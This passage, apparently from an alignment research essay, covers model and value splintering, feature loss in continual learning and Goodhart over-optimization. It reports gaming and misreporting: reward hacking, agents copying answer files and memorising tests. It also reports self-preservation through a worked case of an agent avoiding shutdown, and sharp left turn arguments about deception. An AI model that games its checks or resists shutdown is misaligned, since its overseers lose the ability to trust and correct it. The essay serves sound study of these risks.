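In each of these cases, the translation assumes that the old category is what mattered. Stuart Armstrong's idea of model splintering applies when that assumption is in doubt. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI that had learned this definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. The definition had worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together, until medicine separated them.

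*Model splintering* happens when features that used to occur together no longer do, so that a concept no longer applies well. If a goal depends on that concept, this causes *value splintering*, in which several versions of the goal give the same verdict on every past case but different verdicts on new ones. The hospital agent's value might become "few fevers", "few infections" or "few patients with anything wrong". De Blanc's method would pick one of these by averaging old scores, but the old scores alone aren't enough to establish that it is the right one. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

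In the transplant example, the world changed while the police AI's concepts stayed the same. The hospital agent, by contrast, could learn about infection on a ward where nothing had changed. People can prepare for the first kind of change by watching for unfamiliar situations, such as the first transplant, and having the system stop and ask. When only the agent's concepts have changed, the situation looks familiar to everyone else, so someone would have to monitor those concepts.

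Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the operation of capable AI systems will itself split value concepts. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later becomes able to write clear and convincing explanations that don't match its internal processing, "transparency" could mean either clarity or faithfulness to that processing. Spizzirri holds that the original training can't distinguish the two because the distinction didn't exist then, and that new preference data won't help because people express preferences in the old vocabulary.

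The first claim seems too strong, since people knew long before AI that a plausible explanation can be false. The training lacked examples of explanations that were clear or faithful but not both. New data can help as soon as the people who supply it have noticed the difference. The hospital's doctors already know about infection, so they could easily label cases of infection without fever and fever without infection.

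Some evidence suggests that a small amount of human labelling can substantially help an agent pursue the intended goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) returned to CoinRun, the video game in which an agent had learned to go right instead of picking up the coin. With the coin in random places, their standard agent reached it in 59.1% of levels. A program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, reached it in 55.5%, so most of the standard agent's successes were accidental. Their own agent first explored 50 new levels without any reward and formed two hypotheses about what its training had rewarded: reaching the right-hand side or reaching the coin. A person could then choose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis, which gave the agent a single bit of information. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent reached the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4%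 when it pursued the average of both hypotheses without asking anyone.

This result comes from one game, and the algorithm is proprietary. The coin was also visible in every training level, so the agent only had to decide which of two familiar features mattered and didn't need a new category. The method also relies on a person understanding the difference between the two pictures, which they may be unable to do if the agent has a concept that nobody else has.

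An agent in that position might try to infer what people want by watching their behaviour, but this can also go wrong. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment (2023)* simulated a learner that watched a demonstrator choose between a pink goal and a yellow one. The demonstrator preferred pink, but in some layouts it could reach pink only by using notches, which it didn't understand, so it went to pink in only one of three demonstrations. A learner that assumed the demonstrator shared its own concepts concluded, confidently but wrongly, that yellow was better. A learner that also estimated which concepts the demonstrator had got the right answer. Similarly, an agent that understood disease better than its doctors did might see them leave a condition untreated and conclude that they didn't mind it.

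### Integrating new understanding or keeping it apart

The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent can learn a great deal without its values changing. If the agent fully integrates new understanding into its thinking, that understanding changes the language in which it describes the world, and its values shift. If the agent instead keeps the new understanding separate, something other than the agent has to apply it, and the agent may end up in conflict with whatever that is.

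For example, the hospital could leave its agent unchanged and connect it to a second system that has the concept of infection. The agent lacks the concepts to check the second system's advice, so whatever the second system favours will influence the ward. The dilemma is weak for a single, finished concept, because a program that only outputs a probability of infection has little scope to pursue anything. It is stronger for a system that keeps finding new concepts, because that system has to decide what to investigate and how to use what it finds.

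Benson-Tilsen isn't sure that integration has to change an agent's values, and suggests one way to prevent the change. The agent could use its new understanding to find possible actions, but take one only if the results have a clear meaning in the old language. In the corridor, standing on the fourth square has a clear meaning under φ and standing on the third does not, so the agent would go to the fourth. But if the designers cared about the socket, that would be the wrong choice.

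The rule fails differently in the hospital. In the agent's old concepts, giving every feverish patient a drug to lower their temperature clearly means fewer high readings, so the rule would permit it even if the agent's new understanding predicted slower recoveries. Restricting the agent to clear cases protects against doubtful translations, but it can't correct a proxy, such as temperature readings, that translates perfectly.

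An ideal agent never faces the problem if its initial probabilities cover every hypothesis it will ever consider and its utility function already scores every outcome under each one. When the evidence begins to favour quantum physics over classical physics, the agent shifts probability from one group of hypotheses to another without abandoning an ontology, and every outcome keeps its score.

This reply works for the agent it describes, but it leaves the designers with the harder task of scoring outcomes in terms of theories nobody has thought of yet. De Blanc foresaw a version of this problem in which the designers specify one large model, give utilities for only some of its states, and need the agent to extend them to the rest. If the initial hypotheses are too narrow, the agent will either become confused or represent the new physics awkwardly in its old terms. Its utility function will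 still apply, though perhaps no longer to anything its designers cared about. And in a trained network, nobody has written down a utility function over all hypotheses.

A more promising reply is that values may be attached to things in the world rather than to a particular description of them. A chemist who wanted "dephlogisticated air" could still want the same gas after learning to call it oxygen. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues that values depend on reference. To like blueberries, a person must be able to refer to them, and that reference leaves room for whatever the person later learns about them. If the hospital agent's value referred to the patients' health, and the agent treated fever only as evidence about their health, the concept of infection would help it pursue that value better.

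But a value doesn't come to refer to something automatically. People learn what blueberries are by looking for them, picking them and eating them. The hospital agent knows its patients only through their charts, and its reward in training depended only on temperature readings. If its value had referred to the patients' health instead of the readings, the agent would have received no more reward, and less whenever the two conflicted.

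*Ah Motiva 2* also discusses values about how to decide, such as wanting a parliament to settle new questions. These values can cover subjects that nobody anticipated. But if a parliament can't understand a powerful new technology, whoever does understand it may take over. The hospital could train its agent to consult the doctors about any new kind of patient, but this would help only as long as the agent could explain its new categories in terms the doctors understood.

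### Whether networks keep their old features

If a network adds new features and keeps all its old ones, most of its conceptual changes will be refinements, and its values can keep using the same features. Experiments on *continual learning*, in which a network trains on one task after another, suggest that networks only partly keep their old features.

Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and used sparse autoencoders to track features from the earlier ones. After a network learned a new task, many of its old features seemed to disappear. The researchers fitted a linear translation from the network's new internal activity to its old activity, and many of the features reappeared. In one two-task series, with a training method designed to limit forgetting, almost none were still missing after the translation. Over ten tasks,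 more features disappeared as training went on, and the translation tended to recover somewhat fewer of them.

The researchers needed data from the old task to fit this translation, and the network had no such translation of its own. A value that depends on an old feature may therefore stop working even if the network still contains the information.

An experiment with speech recognition shows how this can happen. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained a network on German, then abruptly switched to French. The network had an encoder that turned sound into internal features and a decoder that turned those features into text. To measure how much German remained accessible, they kept a copy of the original German decoder and connected it to the changing encoder. After 4,000 training updates in French, the German decoder's accuracy at predicting the next piece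 of text had fallen to 25.9%. It scored 25.4% on shuffled input, so it was getting almost no information from the audio.

Yet the encoder retained traces of its first language. Networks with this kind of history relearned that language 14% faster than networks that had never encountered it. Almost all the traces were in the lowest four of the encoder's twelve layers. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low-level features resist change because so many later computations depend on them, while a network can revise a high-level category with little disruption.

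A learned value may be in a similar position to the German decoder. If the rest of the network changes and nothing in training exercises the value, it will receive features that it can no longer interpret. The values that matter most to people probably depend on high-level concepts, such as a patient's recovery, which seem easiest to overwrite. The switch to French was unusually harsh, though, because the network received no more German. Developers can mix old material into new training, and a value that training keeps exercising can adjust along with the features it uses.

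Features also change when the task stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time (2025)* compared early and late pretraining stages of Pythia-1B, a small language model. Detectors for grammatical groups replaced detectors for particular words, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. A value that relied on one of the narrower detectors would have lost its input, and accuracy tests would not have revealed the loss.

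### Whether learned goals survive further training

Brown and Young (2026) studied values directly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a different object. They tested 108 agents on every pair of 24 objects, including some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

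The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents kept their values from the first stage after the second, even for features the second goal didn't include. If the goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly, and it valued the new goal's other feature less than it otherwise would have.

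Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Each stage of training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level. The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Suppose we leave out both effects, set the level to 2, and start every feature's value at zero. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

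| Feature | After the red cross | After the red cross, then the red ring | After the red ring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the start of the second stage, the red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. Training adds the missing 1 and divides it equally between red and ring. Training doesn't lower the value of a cross, so the agent would now choose a blue cross over a blue ring, even though it was most recently rewarded for finding a ring. The order of the stages matters in this example, but its effect in the experiments was fairly small. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

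These results give some hope that early training will last, but they also suggest that a bad goal may be hard to correct later. They don't show what happens when an agent's ontology changes. The second stage used the same kind of maze and the same four shapes as the first, with goals in two of the first stage's three colours. An agent that had only found crosses may have had to learn to recognise rings, but Brown and Young measured the agents' choices, not their internal categories.

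Results from language models are less reassuring. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. After further training on general helpful answers, its score fell to 35.7%. After the same amount of training on programming instead, it scored 65.2%, not significantly different from the original score. The gap between the two versions also appeared in other languages, although all the further training was in English. Reinforcement learning reduced the scores more, and helpfulness training again did more damage than programming training.

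The test had only 30 questions, all in English, and a single AI model graded the answers. Some of the largest drops were in categories such as epistemic humility, so how the model answers may have changed as much as its values. Seawell and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which pretraining on text about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%, though later training weakened the effect.

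Training on general helpful answers seems unlikely to have given the model a new concept of an animal. It more likely changed behaviour closely related to compassion, whereas programming had little to do with compassion. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* that such side effects are common. They trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values in all. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a much better predictor (0.45). If several values share internal features, changing those features could affect all of them at once. These experiments don't test that, because they changed the values directly rather than trying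 to change the concepts behind them.

The usual way of measuring values makes it hard to tell a change in preferences from a change in concepts. *Value Drifts (2025)*, for instance, defines a model's values as the latent positions behind its answers to questions such as whether to stop immigration. A model's answer could change because its preferences have changed, or because it now sorts migrants into different groups and applies its existing preference to each.

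The experiments on values don't establish that the ontology changed, and the experiments on changing features don't involve values. Researchers could combine the two by training an agent in a simulated hospital ward to prevent fevers, using charts that leave out infection. They would then freeze its planner and improve only its forecasts, without any reward, on data where infection affects outcomes. Once the agent grouped patients differently, they could test whether it still favoured the same patients. They could also compare a refinement of the old categories with a change that cuts across them, by varying whether the new data required the agent to keep tracking fever.

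## How better planning can damage learned values

That experiment would change the concepts and keep the planner fixed. The reverse experiment would give the hospital agent a stronger search and keep its charts, forecasts and goal the same. Every plan would keep its old score, but the agent could find plans it used to miss. Some of these may score well without giving the hospital what it wanted.

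Better planning is dangerous because the score used to compare plans is a proxy. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. An agent that compares more plans aims at the score harder, so it is more likely to pick a plan that ranks highest because of a flaw in the score.

### Choosing the best of n plans

Suppose each plan has a true value V, how much good it would do the patients. The agent sees only a score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent draws n plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-n* selection, and raising n is about the simplest way to improve planning.

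Since V and X vary equally, a plan's true value is on average half its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when V and X both average zero, the expected true value is the score times Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If mₙ is the expected largest of n standard normal draws, the highest-scoring of n plans has an average score of √2 × mₙ and an average true value of mₙ / √2.

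| Plans compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value if the agent could see V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As n grows, the winner falls further short of its score, but the patients still gain from every increase. With independent normal errors, more search never does harm on average. Even a very inaccurate score can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every option, which still ranks the options perfectly. Whether more search does harm depends on how the errors relate to the options that the search favours.

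*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the whole gain can vanish if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for every x above 1. Among ten plans, the largest error is typically about 3.9 and the second-largest about 2.5, so true value still affects which plan is chosen. Among a million plans, the two largest errors are typically about 1,200 and 770, while the true values rarely differ by more than 10. The plan with the largest error is then nearly always chosen, and on average it is no better than a plan picked at random.

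Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, networks that predict which answers people prefer, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors are also independent of true value, more optimization keeps helping, but they doubt the errors are independent in practice. When errors are largest for plans that are bad for the patients, more search can leave the patients worse off than no search.

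### A longer plan on the ward

The hospital agent loses a point for every high temperature reading. Suppose a patient whose dressings are changed on time averages 0.2 high readings per shift. Under a second plan, the agent orders something for every patient on every shift. The extra handling raises the average to 0.25 for the first five shifts. By then the nurses are so busy that they stop taking most temperatures, and the average drops to 0.02.

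| Plan | High readings over four shifts | High readings over twelve shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Dressings changed on time | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Constant orders | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The agent that looks four shifts ahead chooses the dressings, while the one that looks twelve shifts ahead chooses the constant orders. Both can use the same world model. The charts already record orders and temperatures, so the agent could have learned from a few hectic weeks in the training data that high readings become rare after five crowded shifts. It can choose the constant orders without a concept of a missed fever or any intention to deceive. Its preference for few high readings hasn't changed, but fewer high readings meant healthier patients only among the plans that the old search could find.

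The agent could also suppress readings by giving every patient a fever-lowering drug before each check. A four-shift search would find that plan too, so the hospital would probably have noticed it during training and ruled it out. Better search is dangerous because it finds flaws that didn't show up in training, so nobody had a chance to correct them.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and used its preferences to train smaller reward models as proxies. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and a proxy picked its favourite. As n grew, the true score (the large model's) first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

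R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after selection. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly with n. If the score peaked at 1,000 answers, then by this formula it would return to its starting level at about 50 billion, far beyond the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues tested. Picking from random samples is a weak form of search, and a planner that builds good options deliberately could reach a much larger d.

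Best-of-n doesn't change the language model's weights, so this decline came from planning alone. Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one presumably had more concepts, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and its proxy score exceeded its true score by almost the same amount. Two sizes are weak evidence, but they suggest that over-optimization doesn't depend on new concepts. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

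Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a proxy can support. In their model, the largest possible gain in true value is roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true values, K is the divergence that the search may use, M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further search brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. More data raises the limit slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew with √(log M), as the model predicts.

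*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents trained on nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, dosing insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. With five of the proxies, larger networks did worse on the true objective, and in four of these cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was a short commute. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast and left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

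A larger network may have new concepts as well as better plans, so this result doesn't isolate planning. Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one task. With more training time, the true reward rose at first and then fell. More accurate observations lowered it slightly. Letting the traffic agent control acceleration more finely, the change closest to a pure skill gain, lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Pan and colleagues call some of their proxies "ontological" misspecifications, but the term refers to how designers measured a concept such as congestion, not to the agent's own categories.

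In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even where the agents exploited the difference between them. Similarly, a hospital that checked would find that fevers and illness usually go together, but it would still be at risk.

### Reward hacking in recent models

*Reward hacking* means raising a measured score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task where an agent must extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file that contained the answers and copied them in two steps.

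Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. V3, which had learned mainly from examples, exploited a flaw in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which had learned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that the rate also rose in four other pairs of models, by a relative 32% to 170%, after training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning.

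If reinforcement learning mostly elicits concepts the model already had, better planning and skill more likely caused this increase. But the training may also have rewarded hacks directly and changed what the models favour. A better test of planning keeps the weights fixed and gives the model more time to think. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way exploited flaws more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort. But for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model exploited flaws less often with more reasoning on at least one task. Extra thinking had a smaller and less consistent effect than training did.

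*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building software such as databases and operating systems. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that used the features together. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, and the researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. More search didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, while stronger models had smaller gaps.

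That second finding seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, but the gap reflects more than cheating. A weak programmer who builds each feature honestly but can't make them work together will also have a large gap. Stronger models may have smaller gaps because they are better programmers, even if they are just as willing to cheat.

Some hacks also come from too little search. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted small grid worlds for language models. In one, the agent earns observed reward for tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden score counts the tomatoes that really are. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. When the researchers trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, the difference between observed and hidden reward grew. They attribute this to poor exploration, with the models settling on a high-reward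 shortcut before they discovered the safe strategy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text games. Models often needed several games to discover a hack, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

Capability doesn't make reward hacking inevitable. In Thaman's standard tasks, two Claude 4.5 models used no exploits, although they used a few when the honest work became harder. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study from November, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring an effect of model size from such comparisons, since the models also differ in training, prompting and other respects.

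Better planning can change an agent's values if training continues, whereas with frozen weights it changes only the agent's behaviour. Once the ward agent finds the plan of constant orders, the plan earns a high score, and training strengthens whatever in the network led to it. The agent may then favour constant orders even when it isn't planning twelve shifts ahead. Thaman cites experiments at Anthropic in which models that had learned to reward hack during training also showed deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some tests.

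### Reasons to avoid being switched off

An agent with an accurate score may still choose dangerous intermediate steps. For example, staying switched on helps with almost any goal that takes continued work. An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to do something because of what it leads to. Longer plans contain more of these incentives because the benefits of such steps often come late.

Suppose the doctors intend to switch the hospital agent off after two shifts because some of its orders look odd. Without the agent, patients would have 0.4 high temperature readings per shift instead of 0.2. The agent can stay on by dropping an effective but odd-looking treatment, which would add 0.5 high readings in total. If it plans over four shifts, staying on prevents only 0.4 high readings, so it lets the doctors switch it off. If it plans over twelve, staying on prevents 2.0, so it drops the treatment.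 Its goal is the same in both cases, and it has no desire to survive. If nobody took temperatures while the agent was off, there would be no high readings to count in those shifts, and the agent would choose to be switched off.

The agent can make this calculation only if its world model includes the program that issues the orders, so this failure may require both a new concept and a longer plan.

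A means can also become a goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) note that people often choose something for what it leads to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them to stay healthy. A system that learns rewards from people's choices may assign value to the means itself. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state where it loses 1 point, and then briefly reaches a goal state where it gains M points before starting again.

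If M is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, repeating the whole cycle earns about 0.97 points per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate state 5 points, staying there forever appears to earn 5 points per step, and the full cycle only about 1.03. An agent that plans well for the long run will therefore stay in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step. Similarly, if a hospital learned an agent's reward from doctors' choices, that reward could wrongly give points for blood tests, and the agent might keep ordering tests instead of treating anyone.

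The experiments on reward hacking provide little direct evidence about shutdown. One of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests checks whether an email assistant is more likely to hide a message that recommends replacing it than one that recommends replacing a different assistant. This test wasn't among the three with the highest average rates of gaming. It is also meant to detect a desire for good ratings, and the assistant could have other motives for hiding the message.

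Çağatan and Zhao tested models in a grid world where the agent can be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score, which measures whether an agent accepts interruption. They read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect and walked straight into it. Its good behaviour depended on this mistake, so a better concept of interruption could make the model less safe, even if its planning stayed the same.

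### Whether better planning serves good values better

If an agent really wants the patients to recover, a stronger search should help it find better treatments, and looking further ahead should help it avoid treatments that do harm later. This is a good reason to want better planners, and several results above support it. With independent normal errors, outcomes improve as search grows, even when half of the score is noise. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully and also did better on the true objective, which was the number of points scored in the game.

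But the reply assumes that the agent's values are good for the plans the new search will find, and training can only test them on plans the old search found. The hospital agent would have passed any test with four-shift plans. It behaved well before the upgrade, but the preference that produced that behaviour also favours constant orders in twelve-shift plans.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the strongest theoretical case against the reply. They study an agent that knows its environment and perfectly optimizes a fixed score for outcomes. To be safe, the score must contain enough information about what its designers want. The required number of bits is at least

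(1 / p) × D,

where p is the average probability that the agent can bring about even the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the required level of performance lies above what the agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary score. If these levels are 0.5 and 0.01 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the designers would have to supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes of information about their preferences. The researchers' own example, a coding agent, would need far more. An outcome in their model is an entire future, so they suppose that describing a single one might take terabytes, and that the designers might have to describe millions or billions of them.

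Random behaviour is safe under these conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with limited information can outperform the random baseline if designers restrict how hard it optimizes. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

The main assumption is that the designers can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. Human preferences have much more structure. A doctor who knows that one patient is better off without an infection can apply this to thousands of others. The researchers also consider outcomes that fall into known groups with the same value, and argue that knowing the groups won't help much if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave richer kinds of generalization for later work. The theorem gives good reason to think that perfectly optimizing a score that generalizes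 poorly is dangerous, but it doesn't establish how well the values of trained networks generalize.

### Combining old and new parts

When an upgraded agent does harm, engineers need to know what to fix. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that they should trace a failure to the specification, learning, execution or an interaction among them, instead of automatically blaming the objective. If the agent has a separate planner and world model, engineers can similarly investigate whether the harm came from the new planning, the new concepts or their interaction by running the old planner with the new world model, and the new planner with the old world model.

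The table applies this to three failures on the ward. In the first, the agent keeps the nurses too busy to take temperatures. In the second, it has started sorting patients by infection alone and ignores dangerous fevers with other causes. In the third, it has learned that it is a program the doctors can switch off, and it avoids being switched off. The new world model differs in each case. In the first, it adds infection but keeps fever and its score.

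| Planner and world model | Too busy to take temperatures | Ignores fever without infection | Avoids being switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner, old model | No | No | No |
| New planner, old model | Yes | No | No |
| Old planner, new model | No | Yes | No |
| New planner, new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third failure appears only when the agent has both upgrades. An agent with the new model but the old planner doesn't look far enough ahead to find a reason to stay on, and an agent with the new planner but the old model can't represent being off. Someone who tested each upgrade separately would therefore miss the failure and approve both.

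If all three upgraded pairs fail, either upgrade alone is enough to cause the failure. If the old pair fails too, the problem was there before the upgrade. A new model can even repair a planning failure. For example, an agent that scores patients by infection alone gains nothing from missing temperature readings, so it has no reason to overload the nurses.

In practice, the test will produce failure rates instead of a clear yes or no. Suppose the old pair fails in 1% of cases, the new planner with the old model in 3%, the old planner with the new model in 2%, and the new pair in 20%. The new planner alone adds 2 points and the new model alone adds 1, so the new pair would fail in 4% of cases if the two effects simply added. The other 16 points come from the combination.

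The engineers also have to decide how the old goal applies to the new world model. If they use a poor translation of the kind de Blanc studied, a pair may fail even though its planner and model are both sound. They can check for this by trying more than one translation.

A language model has no separate planner that engineers can remove, because the same weights hold its concepts, plans and dispositions. Transplanting some of its layers into an older version wouldn't solve this problem, because the parts may no longer work together, as happened with Plantinga and colleagues' German decoder after the encoder switched to French. An agent assembled that way might fail only because one half can't process the other's output, and that failure wouldn't be evidence about its values.

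Researchers can still run partial versions of the test. They can keep the weights fixed and vary how long a model has to think, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did, although the model may form temporary concepts in its notes as it thinks. They can also ask old and new models to choose from the same fixed list of plans, which removes most of the need for search, or explain a new concept in the prompt instead of retraining the model. None of these methods fully separates the effects of new concepts from those of better planning, and a hack that training has already reinforced may persist even after researchers limit the model to its old amount of search.

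Zhao and colleagues came closest to running the whole test, by pairing several coding agents with three outer search strategies. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under every strategy. The gap was largest for Codex under a strategy that always keeps the version with the best visible score, and for OpenCode under a branching tree search. So the effect of a search strategy depends on the agent. But the agents weren't older and newer versions of one system, and each also did its own planning inside the outer search.

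### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the new planner causes the failure when paired with the old model, the simplest remedy is to search less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for some common selection methods, true value either moves in one direction as search increases or changes direction once. When it rises and then falls, there is one best amount of search, and finding it requires measuring true value. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes labelling a sample of options, checking how true value changes among those with the highest proxy scores, and setting n accordingly. An average over all the options could easily hide a problem among the highest-scoring ones.

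Designers can also repair the score or remove the opportunity to exploit it. Capping the score keeps a few huge errors from dominating it, which addresses the failure Kwa and colleagues describe. Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, for example by restricting file access and checking each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate hardly changed. On the ward, the hospital could count a missed temperature check as a high reading. The agent would then gain nothing by keeping the nurses busy, however far ahead it looked.

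*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, an online essay, suggests describing a goal in several overlapping ways, giving the planner only some of the descriptions, and using the rest to check its plan. If someone asks for coffee, the check might be that the number of people in the house stays the same. A plan that passes without being designed to pass is more likely to be what the person wanted. If the plan fails, the agent should shut down. The hospital could withhold the number of temperatures taken and the length of each patient's stay from the planner and use them as checks.

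The proposal fails if the planner knows about the check, because it will then look for plans that pass the check. The essay tries to avoid this by keeping information about the check out of the search. One commenter objects that any such check will also block unexpected clever solutions, since people call a surprising plan clever only when they like the result. The author replies that an exploit takes advantage of a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that the held-back descriptions contain information about the real one. That seems right for descriptions of things people actually want, but less convincing for descriptions of how they expect the job to be done.

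Another option is to compare the new agent's choices with those of an older, trusted agent. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors based on this idea, but each performed poorly on at least one task.

These measures do little for an agent that fails with the old planner and the new model, because searching less won't make it care about fevers without infection. The hospital would have to train it on patients who have a fever or an infection but not both, or make sure it keeps its old categories. Training on more of these patients wouldn't stop the constant orders, as long as a missed reading still counts as a good one.

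When a failure requires both new concepts and better planning, removing either one prevents it. For shutdown avoidance, the planning horizon is probably easier to limit. The hospital can set how many shifts the agent looks ahead, but it can't easily stop a learning agent from working out that the ward's orders come from a program that someone can switch off.

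## Whether sharp left turn arguments run the two together

In the best-known arguments that a sharp left turn is coming, new concepts and better planning are parts of a single leap in capability. If the hospital agent took such a turn, these arguments wouldn't help its engineers decide whether to limit its search or examine its concepts.

### The argument in four steps

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published sharp left turn arguments in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system starts to perform well in domains far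 from its training, and the restraints fail: it tries to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators when that is useful. Soares doesn't assume that the system has redesigned itself, since humans outdid the other animals without understanding or rewriting their own brains.

Yudkowsky (2022) reaches the same conclusion in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The shared argument has four steps:

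1. Capabilities generalise far. A system that does well enough in training can go on to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without explicit training for its most skilled feats.
2. Capabilities have a common core. Very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training finds those lessons again and again.
3. The objective is a free parameter. The core works with almost any objective, and nothing comparable pulls a system towards the one its designers wanted.
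4. Alignment therefore fails in the transition. The system's abilities carry over to new situations, but its good behaviour doesn't.

The second and third steps differ because of feedback. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But an objective can match the training score on every test case and still go wrong elsewhere, without causing a failed prediction that would reveal the problem.

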